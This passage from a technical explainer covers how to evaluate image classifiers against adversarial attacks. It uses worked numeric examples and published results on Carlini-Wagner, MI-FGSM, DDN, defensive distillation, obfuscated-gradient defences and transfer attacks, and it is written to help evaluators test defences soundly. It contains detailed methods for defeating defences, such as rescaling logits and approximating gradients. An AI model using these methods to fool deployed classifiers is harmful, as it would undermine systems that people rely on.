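0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.055, 0.0775, 0.0888, 0.0831, 0.0803, 0.0789

The smallest value that works is 0.0803.

**MI-FGSM.** Lowering either input raises the loss, so every step lowers both by α. After all the steps, δ = (−ε, −ε) and the margin is 1 − 7ε. With ε = 0.10, the margin is 0.3 and the attack fails. With ε = 0.15 and ten steps of 0.015, the margin is 0.055 after nine steps and −0.05 after the tenth, so the attack succeeds only on the last step. The smallest ε that reaches the boundary is 1/7, or about 0.143.

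| Attack | δ | Final margin | L2 distance | L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, c = 0.04 | (−0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Carlini-Wagner, c above 0.08 | (−0.12, −0.16) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| MI-FGSM, ε = 0.10 | (−0.10, −0.10) | 0.3 | 0.141 | 0.10 |
| MI-FGSM, ε = 0.15 | (−0.15, −0.15) | −0.05 | 0.212 | 0.15 |

Each attack does better on the distance it is designed to keep small. Carlini-Wagner needs an L2 distance of 0.20, compared with 0.212 for MI-FGSM at ε = 0.15, but its largest change to any coordinate is 0.16, compared with 0.15 for MI-FGSM.

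Momentum makes no difference in this example. The gradient always points the same way, so the accumulated gradient does too, and I-FGSM would take the same steps. A single FGSM step of 0.15 would reach the same point.

The gap between the two distances is small here because the gradient's entries, 3 and 4, are similar. For any linear margin m with gradient g, the L2 distance to the boundary is m/‖g‖₂ and the L∞ distance is m/‖g‖₁. Suppose a classifier has 100 inputs and a margin of 0.1, with one gradient entry of 1 and 99 of 0.01. The smallest L∞ perturbation changes every input by 0.050, so its L2 length is 0.50. The smallest L2 perturbation has a length of 0.10, but it changes one input by 0.099. An evaluator who used the wrong attack would overestimate the L2 distance by a factor of five or the L∞ distance by a factor of two.

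### How far past the boundary each attack goes

The Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 stops at the decision boundary, while MI-FGSM keeps raising the loss as long as its budget allows. Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, used this difference to detect attacks. They measured the length of the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the label the model predicts. This length tends to be large near a boundary, where the model is least certain.

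In the two-input example, this length is 1.34 for the original image and 2.5 for the Carlini-Wagner image. With a budget of 0.30, MI-FGSM reaches a margin of −1.1, where the length is 1.25, close to the original. Li and colleagues found the same pattern on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where gradient length clearly separated L2 adversarial examples from clean images, but not L∞ ones. They added a second detector that examines the pixels.

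An evaluator shouldn't test a detector like this only with Carlini-Wagner examples at κ = 0, because those are the easiest to catch. Raising κ moves the examples further past the decision boundary. An attacker who knows about the detector can also include it in the attack's loss.

### What changes when the logits are rescaled

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number doesn't affect a classifier's robustness, but it can change the result of an attack.

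If the logits in the example double, the margin becomes 2 and the gradient's length becomes 10. The distance to the boundary stays at 0.20, and the threshold for c halves to 0.04.

The same positive value of the confidence parameter κ also requires a smaller perturbation after the logits are doubled. With the original logits and κ = 1, the attack has to lower the margin from 1 to −1, which takes a perturbation of length 0.40. With doubled logits, it has to lower the margin from 2 to −1, which takes a perturbation of length 0.30. To get the same image as before, the evaluator would have to double κ as well.

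The logits of real models differ in scale by much more than a factor of two. When Carlini and Wagner applied defensive distillation at its usual setting, the absolute values of a network's logits added up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for the ordinary network. The same κ is therefore much easier for an attack to reach on the distilled network. An evaluator who compares models at a fixed κ should also report the typical size of their logits.

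The best c also varies between images on the same scale, because their margins and gradients differ, so one fixed c can't suit a whole dataset. When *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, the best values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32). Adversarially trained models often needed higher values.

If the logits are 200 times as large, the margin is 200 and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. Even if MI-FGSM's code avoids dividing by zero, the attack returns the original image. An evaluator would then count the image as robust at any budget, although the nearest adversarial example is still 0.20 away.

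In this classifier, the gradient becomes zero at a margin of about 18, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 − 10⁻⁸ to 1. If the wrong class's logit also depended on the image, part of the gradient would stay nonzero up to a margin of roughly 100.

The margin loss still works at this scale. Its gradient is 200 times as large as before, and the threshold for c falls to 0.0004. The released code succeeds with its first value of c, 0.001, then tries smaller ones and still finds an adversarial example at a distance of about 0.20.

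The simplest fix is to use the margin loss in MI-FGSM as well. Another is to divide the logits by a constant before the softmax, which made PGD effective again in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. But Carlini and Wagner found that on distilled networks, dividing the logits made L-BFGS work again but not FGSM, and they couldn't explain why.

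Very small logits can make the Carlini-Wagner attack fail too. Dividing the logits in the example by two million would raise the threshold for c to 160,000, which is larger than any value the released code tries by default.

Before running either attack, an evaluator can compute one cross-entropy gradient for each test image and count the entries that are exactly zero. If almost all the entries are zero, a failed MI-FGSM run is not evidence of robustness.

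### Turning distances into robust accuracy

Dong and colleagues left optimisation-based attacks such as Carlini-Wagner out of their experiments as "not directly comparable" because these attacks can't explicitly control the distance. An evaluator can make them comparable by converting the distances into robust accuracy. Robust accuracy at any ε is the share of test images whose distance is greater than ε.

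One Carlini-Wagner run per image is enough to calculate accuracy at every ε. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* uses this method to plot accuracy against budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) does the same and calls the result a robustness–perturbation curve. Since the distances found are upper bounds on the true minimum distances, the true curve can't lie above the measured one.

The distance and the budget must use the same metric. In the two-input example, the Carlini-Wagner image has an L∞ distance of 0.16, so an evaluator with an L∞ budget of 0.15 would count the classifier as robust, but MI-FGSM finds an error within that budget. Estimating L∞ robust accuracy from distances requires an attack that minimises L∞ distance.

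### Turning fixed-budget runs into distances

An evaluator can get a distance from MI-FGSM by running it at different budgets and finding the smallest one that works. *AttackBench* does this in ten runs per image. For L∞ attacks, it starts at ε = 1/255. If the first run fails, it doubles the budget until the attack succeeds; otherwise, it halves the budget until the attack fails. It uses the remaining runs for a binary search between the largest budget that failed and the smallest that worked.

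On the two-input classifier, the search would try these budgets, in units of 1/255:

1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 48, 40, 36

The attack fails up to 32, succeeds at 64, 48 and 40, and fails at 36. The estimated distance is therefore 40/255, or 0.157, which is 10% above the true minimum of 0.143. Finding the right range took seven of the ten runs. If the evaluator had started at 32/255, the first two runs would have found the range, and the other eight would have narrowed the estimate to within 1% of the true value.

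*AttackBench* allows each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for ten runs of 100 steps. This search works well with strong fixed-budget attacks. Two of them took the top places in the benchmark's L∞ ranking on CIFAR-10, ahead of attacks designed to minimise distance.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* reports both kinds of score for MI-FGSM, under the name MIM. The table shows the results for four CIFAR-10 models under L∞.

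| Model | Accuracy without attack | Median distance | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained with PGD | 87.3% | 0.032 | 50.9% |
| TRADES, a variant of adversarial training | 84.9% | 0.040 | 58.1% |
| Convex, trained for provable robustness | 66.3% | 0.016 | 34.9% |
| RSE, which adds random noise inside the network | 86.1% | 0.019 | 25.1% |

The scores for the PGD-trained model agree with each other. By definition, robust accuracy is about 50% when the budget equals the median distance. The model's median distance is 0.032, slightly above the budget of 8/255 (0.031), so its robust accuracy should be just over 50%.

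Of the last two models, RSE has the larger median distance, but Convex has the higher robust accuracy at 8/255, so their curves must cross somewhere between those budgets. RSE starts with much higher accuracy but loses it faster as the budget grows. The ranking of the two adversarially trained models also changes in the benchmark's white-box tests, where TRADES is ahead at a budget of 0.05 and behind at 0.15. Evaluators should therefore plot the whole curve when comparing models, because the model that appears better can depend on the budget chosen or on the use of the median alone.

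### Which attack to use

The Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 and a full search over c is a good choice for estimating L2 distance if there is enough computing time. It estimates the distance directly, so the result doesn't depend on a budget chosen in advance.

For a pass-or-fail test at a fixed L∞ budget, a fixed-budget attack takes less computation and uses the right distance. If the evaluator has full access to the model, larger steps with clipping are safer than MI-FGSM's usual ε/T. In the two-input example at ε = 0.15, the attack on either input would fail if one of its ten steps were reversed. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* uses 20 steps of 0.15ε, so the attack can reach the edge of the budget in seven steps and use the other 13 for corrections. Momentum is optional in this kind of test, so I-FGSM or PGD would also work.

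MI-FGSM is the natural attack to try first in a transfer test. Suppose a second classifier has the margin 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.4, so its boundary is slightly further from the original image. The Carlini-Wagner example computed on the first classifier leaves a margin of 0.1 on the second, so it doesn't transfer. MI-FGSM's example also fails at ε = 0.15, where the margin is 0.05, but succeeds at ε = 0.20, where the margin is −0.3. Carlini-Wagner with κ = 1 would succeed too, with a perturbation of length 0.40. To use Carlini-Wagner in transfer tests, though, the evaluator has to choose κ to suit the source model's logits and then check that the perturbation is still within the allowed distance.

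Reducing the Carlini-Wagner attack's iterations to save computing time is risky. Dividing 1,000 iterations among nine values of c leaves about 111 for each, and a nearly black pixel can need several hundred iterations to move at the default learning rate. An evaluator who does this would have to raise the learning rate and check on a few images that a longer run doesn't find much smaller distances.

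A faster minimum-norm attack is usually a better choice. The decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), from *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks*, has no constant c. At each step, it moves in the direction that raises the cross-entropy, then rescales the whole perturbation to a chosen length. It reduces that length by a small percentage if the current image is adversarial and increases it by the same percentage if not. With 5% changes and a starting length of 1, DDN would reach a distance of 0.2004 on the two-input classifier after 45 gradient computations, very close to the true minimum of 0.20.

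In the paper's untargeted ImageNet test, DDN took less than ten minutes to attack 1,000 images, while Carlini-Wagner took more than 35 hours and found larger perturbations. DDN normalises its gradients, so it can handle very small ones. But because it uses cross-entropy, it stops making progress when large logits make the gradient exactly zero, as MI-FGSM does.

DDN works only for L2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) introduces an attack for L0, L1, L2 and L∞ that adjusts its budget as it runs. It searches within the current budget for the image that the model misclassifies most confidently, while changing the budget to bring that image closer to the decision boundary. An evaluator can therefore estimate an L∞ distance in one run instead of repeating MI-FGSM at ten budgets.

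## Testing a defence with full access to the model

Researchers who propose a defence usually show that known attacks fail against it. An attack may fail because the defence has moved the nearest adversarial examples further from the original inputs, as intended, or because it has broken the attack's search for them. An evaluator with full access to the model can investigate which happened. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner set out to test, is the best-known case of a broken search.

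### How defensive distillation works

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a method for compressing networks. Ordinary distillation trains a small network to copy the output probabilities of a large one. Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size, and a softmax with a temperature T:

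F(x)ᵢ = exp(Z(x)ᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(Z(x)ⱼ/T)

A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defence has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, at temperature T.
2. Run the teacher on the training images, still at temperature T, and keep its probabilities as "soft labels".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature to 1 when using the second network.

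Soft labels carry more information than ordinary ones. For a badly written 7, the teacher might assign probabilities of 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1, while the ordinary label is just 7. Papernot and colleagues expected this information to produce a smoother model, whose output changes less when the input changes slightly.

They tested the defence with JSMA, the earlier L0 attack, on 100 images from each dataset. For each image, they targeted all nine wrong classes and let the attack change at most 112 input values. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

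| Training temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

At T = 100, the attack on MNIST succeeded on only four of its 900 targets. Distillation changed accuracy on unmodified images by less than 1.4 percentage points. Papernot and colleagues estimated that the share of input values an attacker must change rose from 1.55% to 14.08% on MNIST, and from 0.39% to 2.57% on CIFAR-10.

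### Why the earlier attacks failed

The argument that distillation makes a model smoother relies on the derivative of the softmax:

∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ = (1/T)·Fᵢ·Σₗ Fₗ·(∂Zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂Zₗ/∂xⱼ)

If the logits stay the same, a higher T makes this derivative smaller. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the network would remain less sensitive at T = 1, because resetting the temperature doesn't alter its weights.

But the logits grow with the training temperature. Training rewards confident answers at any temperature, so a network trained at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times as large, which cancels the factor 1/T. These logits stay large when the temperature returns to 1. As a result, when Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the logits on MNIST in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, their absolute values added up to 482 on the distilled network and 5.8 on the ordinary one.

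With logits this large, the probabilities usually round to exactly 0 and 1, which makes the cross-entropy gradient zero. This effect had already appeared in the original tests. At T = 100, the average size of the gradient's entries was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with eight without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was less sensitive to its input.

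Rescaling the logits doesn't change any label, so the distilled network has the same adversarial examples at T = 1 as at T = 100, where its gradients are still usable.

Zero gradients stopped L-BFGS, DeepFool and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities. The version that uses logits failed because it changes a pixel only if doing so raises the target's logit and lowers the sum of the others. If a change raises the target's logit by 10 but the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack may not make it, even though that class has almost no chance of being predicted. Distillation magnifies these irrelevant differences along with the logits.

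Carlini and Wagner repaired JSMA by dividing the logits by T, taking the gradient of the resulting probabilities and using a simpler score to choose pixels. The repaired attack succeeded on 96.4% of attempts against the distilled MNIST network, changing 36 pixels on average, so JSMA's original failure was not evidence of robustness. Against an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% of attempts, changing 45 pixels on average. This difference doesn't show that distillation makes a network weaker, because they had tuned the changes to the distilled network.

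### How much distance distillation added

In their main paper, Carlini and Wagner trained distilled networks at T = 100 and ran their L0, L2 and L∞ attacks on them. The attacks did not have to be modified, because the margin loss uses the logits directly. All three succeeded on every image.

That 100% isn't directly comparable with JSMA's 0.45%, because JSMA could change only 112 values and the Carlini-Wagner attacks had no limit. The table therefore compares mean distances before and after distillation, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for attacks without a limit.

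| Attack and target | MNIST, ordinary → distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary → distilled |
|---|---|---|
| L0, easiest class | 8.5 → 10 | 5.9 → 7.4 |
| L0, random class | 16 → 19 | 13 → 15 |
| L0, hardest class | 33 → 36 | 24 → 29 |
| L2, easiest class | 1.36 → 1.7 | 0.17 → 0.36 |
| L2, random class | 1.76 → 2.2 | 0.33 → 0.60 |
| L2, hardest class | 2.60 → 2.9 | 0.51 → 0.92 |
| L∞, easiest class | 0.13 → 0.14 | 0.0092 → 0.002 |
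| L∞, random class | 0.16 → 0.18 | 0.013 → 0.023 |
| L∞, hardest class | 0.23 → 0.25 | 0.019 → 0.038 |

The L0 results contradict the original claim most directly. Papernot and colleagues had estimated that the defence would force an attacker to change about nine times as many values on MNIST. For a random target class, the Carlini-Wagner attack had to change 19 pixels with the defence, compared with 16 without it. Even for the hardest class it had to change 36, well within JSMA's limit of 112.

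Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "has added almost no value". This is fair for MNIST, where the mean distances rose by 8% to 25%, but less accurate for CIFAR-10, where the L2 distance rose by 82% for a random class and the L∞ distance rose by 77%. They nevertheless describe their L∞ attack as performing "approximately equally" on distilled networks.

The CIFAR-10 perturbations were still small. An L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over the image, changes each colour value by less than three grey levels. The average L∞ distance of 0.023 is about six grey levels, within the common limit of eight. The defence would therefore give little practical protection, but "almost no value" overstates the result.

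The L∞ figure of 0.002 for the easiest class on CIFAR-10 is probably a misprint. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation with an L∞ distance of 0.002 has an L2 distance of at most 0.11. If the figure were right, the L∞ attack would have found much smaller L2 perturbations than the L2 attack, whose perturbations averaged 0.36.

Carlini and Wagner also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell rapidly as the temperature rose, as in the original tests. The mean distance found by the L2 attack had a correlation of only −0.05 with temperature. Raising the temperature therefore made JSMA fail without making the network more robust.

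This experiment covered only MNIST, so it doesn't explain the larger distances on CIFAR-10. It also can't separate the effect of soft labels from that of ordinary training, because even the network at T = 1 was trained on soft labels. Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence a second way, by computing high-confidence adversarial examples on an ordinary network and using them to fool the distilled one.

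### Defences that hide the gradient in other ways

The margin loss gets around the problem that distillation creates, but other defences interfere with gradients in ways that a change of loss can't fix. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference. All nine were presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without proofs. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the researchers' term for when a defence's design deprives attacks of useful gradients. The researchers' attacks broke six of these defences completely and one partly.

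They used PGD for L∞ budgets and Carlini and Wagner's weighted sum for L2, and ran 100 to 10,000 iterations. They thought the choice of optimiser mattered far less than using an iterative attack. Most of their work went into recovering a useful gradient, which they did in three ways.

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. To get a useful gradient, the attack runs the real encoding on the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass.

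**Averaging over randomness.** If a defence changes the image or the network at random, one gradient reflects only one random draw, so the attack averages the gradients from several draws. Ten draws were enough against stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network.

**Changing variables.** Some defences run a long optimisation on the image before classifying it, and the gradient vanishes or explodes when it is backpropagated through the steps. The attack can instead search over a different variable that maps to images the optimisation leaves unchanged.

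The table compares the accuracy the defences' developers reported with the accuracy Athalye and colleagues measured. Budgets are L∞ unless marked, and L2 budgets are root-mean-square changes per value. A dash means there is no directly comparable figure.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
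| Input transformations | ImageNet, 0.005 (L2) | over 60% | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | – | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | – | 5% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST, 0.005 (L2) | – | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.015 | 16% | 15% |
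| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 45.8% | 47% |

The developers of random resizing and padding had called an attack on the full range of random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy to zero by averaging gradients over a sample of those choices, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model erred in all ten trials.

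Local intrinsic dimensionality detects adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly, and its developers didn't intend it as a defence. It missed high-confidence adversarial examples, even when the attack wasn't designed to evade the detector.

Adding a broken defence to adversarial training can make a model less robust. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but the new attack reduced it to 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. Athalye and colleagues attribute the difference to the relatively weak attack used to train the combined model.

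Cascade adversarial training and ordinary adversarial training were the two defences whose claims held up, but the claim for cascade adversarial training was modest. At a budget of 0.015 it kept only 15% accuracy, while ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%. The developers of cascade adversarial training had already tested it with the Carlini-Wagner attack, a strong optimisation-based method, so their estimate was realistic.

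### Adversarial training at its stated budget

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues introduced, chooses network weights θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum of J(x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

In adversarial training, PGD attacks the current network on each batch of training images, and the network then trains on the attacked images. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps of two grey levels each and limited the total change to any pixel value to eight. The method adds nothing that obstructs computing the gradient with respect to the image. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients, and their attacks didn't invalidate the claims Mądry and colleagues had made.

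On MNIST, FGSM with a budget of 0.3 reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network had 94.0% accuracy under PGD with the margin loss, but PGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps and 20 restarts reduced its accuracy to 89.3%. An evaluator who stopped after one margin-loss run would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 4.7 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, the defence's claimed accuracy of about 46% on adversarial images held up, but the network still misclassified more than half of them. The defence's training also lowered accuracy on unmodified images to 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary network of the same design.

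These figures apply only near the budget used in training. The MNIST network's accuracy drops sharply soon after ε exceeds 0.3. Mądry and colleagues also report good accuracy against L2 perturbations of up to 4.5, which are large enough to confuse a person. The Carlini-Wagner attack fooled an ordinary MNIST network with an average L2 perturbation of only 1.36 when targeting the easiest class. An evaluator should check such a large improvement with a minimum-norm L2 attack before accepting it, because training against L∞ attacks doesn't guarantee robustness under L2.

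### Comparing 16 models in one benchmark

Researchers often test their own defences with different attacks and settings, which makes the results hard to compare. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* tested 15 attacks on eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet images. Its first author, Yinpeng Dong, also led the work on MI-FGSM. Dong's team kept each attack's settings the same across models, but adapted the white-box attacks where a defence hid or randomised the gradient.

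The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255. NATTACK uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients, to find which random changes to an image are likely to cause an error.

| Model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-56 | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained with PGD | 56.0% | 48.3% | 50.9% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 60.9% | 56.8% | 58.1% | 55.8% |
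| Convex | 36.6% | 34.3% | 34.9% | 33.1% |
| DeepDefense, trained to enlarge perturbations | 9.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 31.2% | 3.2% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| RSE | 29.0% | 23.5% | 25.1% | 48.6% |
| ADP, three networks trained to give diverse predictions | 56.0% | 12.2% | 16.7% | 2.4% |

MI-FGSM and I-FGSM both reduced accuracy to zero on two models, but MI-FGSM left accuracy 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points higher on the other six. Both took 20 steps of the same size, so momentum was the main difference between them. This is further evidence that momentum doesn't help an evaluator with full access to the model.

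The choice of attack can also change how defences compare. ADP and the PGD-trained model both had 56.0% accuracy under FGSM, but under MI-FGSM ADP had 16.7% and the PGD-trained model 50.9%. NATTACK reduced ADP's accuracy to 2.4%, so the MI-FGSM figure also greatly overstated its robustness. Random outputs make NATTACK's search unreliable, which probably explains NATTACK's poor result on RSE.

The ranking of the defences also depends on the attack budget. TRADES is less accurate than the PGD-trained model without an attack, more accurate at a budget of 8/255, and less accurate again at 0.15. A budget of 0.15 is almost five times the one used to train both models, so a defender concerned only with small changes to the input would still choose TRADES.

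The benchmark includes the Carlini-Wagner attack only for L2 and plots its results as curves. To measure accuracy at each budget, Dong's team ran the attack for 100 iterations, whereas its released code allows up to 10,000 for each value of c. The curves may therefore overstate robustness, especially for models on which the attack converges slowly.

A second set of curves shows accuracy against attack strength, meaning the number of iterations or model queries. For the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the curves use 10, 20, 30 and 40 iterations at an L2 budget of 1.0. In the benchmark, a model that falls to zero accuracy after 100 iterations counts as more resistant than one that falls after ten. Athalye and colleagues reject this comparison as a measure of robustness, because making an attack slower doesn't remove the adversarial examples. The curves still show how much computation an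 attack needs, and the ranking of defences can also change with attack strength.

Models trained with PGD-based adversarial training were the most robust in the benchmark, and their advantage extended from L∞ to L2 attacks. On ImageNet, the best white-box results came from feature denoising, which combines adversarial training with layers that remove noise inside the network. Because the rankings varied, Dong's team advised researchers to report whole curves. The team did so in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), and *Adversarial Frontiers* still argues in 2026 that evaluations should be based on accuracy at every budget.

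### The attacks in recent defence papers

The Carlini-Wagner attack still appears regularly in defence papers, sometimes in its original form. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, for example, runs it alongside FGSM and PGD at 41 L∞ budgets on MNIST and 35 on CIFAR-10, to show both the typical L2 distance and how accuracy falls as the L∞ budget grows.

Researchers have also used the original attack beyond the usual image datasets. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) applies the L2 version to part of a network that stands in for human readers when choosing CT scan settings. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) tests adversarially trained models with the original attack, FGSM, DeepFool and PGD.

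Other papers use "C&W" for a fixed-budget L∞ attack, probably PGD with the margin loss. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) runs this attack for 30 steps and also reports an ensemble accuracy, which counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly without an attack and under FGSM, two PGD runs and C&W. This is more informative than the C&W score alone, because the model may misclassify different images under different attacks. The paper's defence raised the ensemble accuracy by 4.99% for one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network.

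*Robust Alignment* (2026) reports C&W results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, averaged over three training runs. For each run, it uses the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD. Both papers also test with AutoAttack, so C&W is no longer their main evidence.

*Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) describes MI-FGSM as a way to improve transfer, but the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack as common ways to evaluate robustness.

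A high C&W score still needs careful interpretation. *DIGN* (2026) describes a defence that uses noise and an image filter, and reports 78.83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 100 steps of PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss. That is only 3.3 percentage points below the defence's accuracy without an attack, 82.09%. PGD with this loss lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model by about 40 points. AutoAttack lowers DIGN's accuracy further, to 75.68%.

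The same network has 82.07% accuracy under an L2 version of PGD, 0.02 points below its accuracy without an attack. Either the L2 budget was very small or the attack barely worked. Several of the defences that failed in 2018 relied on random noise or image filters, so an evaluator should rerun the attacks with gradients averaged over the noise and a usable derivative for the filter. A Carlini-Wagner L2 run with the same corrections would then show whether the distance to the nearest error has grown.

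## Testing whether adversarial examples transfer between models

Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that defences which hide a model's gradients usually leave its decision boundaries almost unchanged. A similar undefended model therefore has many of the same adversarial examples. An evaluator can use that model's gradients to compute examples, then test them on the defended model.

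Transfer attacks belong in robustness tests with full access to the target model, even though they are best known for use without it. An attacker who can read the target's parameters can also train a second model and attack that one. Any transferred image that stays within the budget ε and causes the target to make an error is an adversarial example for the target, regardless of which model's gradient was used to compute it.

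Suppose a defended model classifies 950 of 1,000 images correctly. A direct attack turns 100 of them into errors, which suggests a robust accuracy of 85%. Adversarial examples computed on an undefended model turn 400 into errors, including 60 of the same 100. Together, the two attacks cause errors on 440 images, so robust accuracy is at most 51%. The direct attack therefore missed 340 images that had adversarial examples within the budget. Even a sound attack misses a few, but missing 340 means the model's gradients were misleading or the evaluator ran the attack badly.

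A failed transfer test is much weaker evidence about the target model's robustness than a successful one. The target's decision boundary may differ from the source's just enough to put the transferred images on the correct side, while other adversarial examples lie close by.

### Raising κ until the examples transfer

Carlini and Wagner advise anyone who proposes a defence to test transfer with high-confidence adversarial examples. A large κ puts these examples well past the source model's decision boundary, so a model with a slightly different boundary is more likely to misclassify them too.

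Carlini and Wagner measured how the confidence parameter κ affects transfer on MNIST by training two ordinary networks, each on half of the training data. They computed adversarial examples on one network with κ between 0 and 40 and tried them on the other. The transfer rate rose roughly linearly until κ reached 20, where it levelled off near 100%. When they replaced the second network with one trained by defensive distillation, the rate reached 100% only at κ = 40.

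Distillation therefore made transfer harder but didn't prevent it. The distilled network's unusually large logits can't explain the higher threshold, because κ applies to the source model's logits, and the source model was an ordinary network in both tests.

At κ = 20, the source model gives the target class about 485 million times the probability of any other class. A larger κ also requires a larger perturbation. In a linear model where the correct class leads by 5 logits, κ = 20 requires a perturbation five times as long as κ = 0 does, and κ = 40 requires one nine times as long. The transfer rates are reported without perturbation sizes, so they show that distillation can't block transfer but not how large a perturbation transfer requires. An evaluator who repeats the test should measure each perturbation and count only those within the budget.

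A κ that makes examples transfer on MNIST may do little for transfer on other datasets. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on Inception v3 with κ = 10 and up to 250 iterations. The attack fooled Inception v3 on every image, but only 5.7% of the examples fooled Inception v4, a later network from the same family. MI-FGSM examples fooled Inception v4 36.6% of the time. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because MI-FGSM could change every value by up to 15 grey levels, while the Carlini-Wagner attack was designed to keep its changes small. Still, the 5.7% result shows why a low transfer rate at one value of κ is weak evidence that a defence works.

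### Momentum and transfer in the 2017 tests

Dong and colleagues designed MI-FGSM to produce adversarial examples that transfer between models. They computed examples on each of four ordinary ImageNet networks and tested them on all seven networks in their study. The other three were trained with ensemble adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples computed on other models to the training data. The attack limited perturbations to 16/255 and ran for ten steps with μ = 1. All seven networks classified the 1,000 original images correctly. The table gives success rates for examples computed on Inception v3.

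| Target model | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (the source) | 72.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Inception v4 | 28.2% | 22.8% | 48.8% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 26.2% | 19.9% | 48.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 25.3% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained with three models | 11.3% | 7.5% | 15.1% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained with four models | 10.9% | 6.4% | 15.2% |
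| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 4.8% | 4.1% | 7.8% |

I-FGSM is much stronger than FGSM on the source model but weaker on every other model. Momentum removes this trade-off, and MI-FGSM's transfer rate was 1.8 to 3.0 times I-FGSM's across all 12 pairs of different ordinary networks. The cause is unsettled and could be either steadier steps or just longer perturbations. Xie and colleagues found a similar gain on 5,000 other images at a budget of 15/255, where transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4 was 14.8% with I-FGSM and 36.6% with MI-FGSM.

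The choice of source model affects transfer rates about as much as momentum does. MI-FGSM examples made on Inception-ResNet v2 fooled Inception v3 69.8% of the time, but those made on Inception v3 fooled Inception-ResNet v2 only 48.0% of the time. An evaluator who gets a low rate from one source model may just have picked a poor source.

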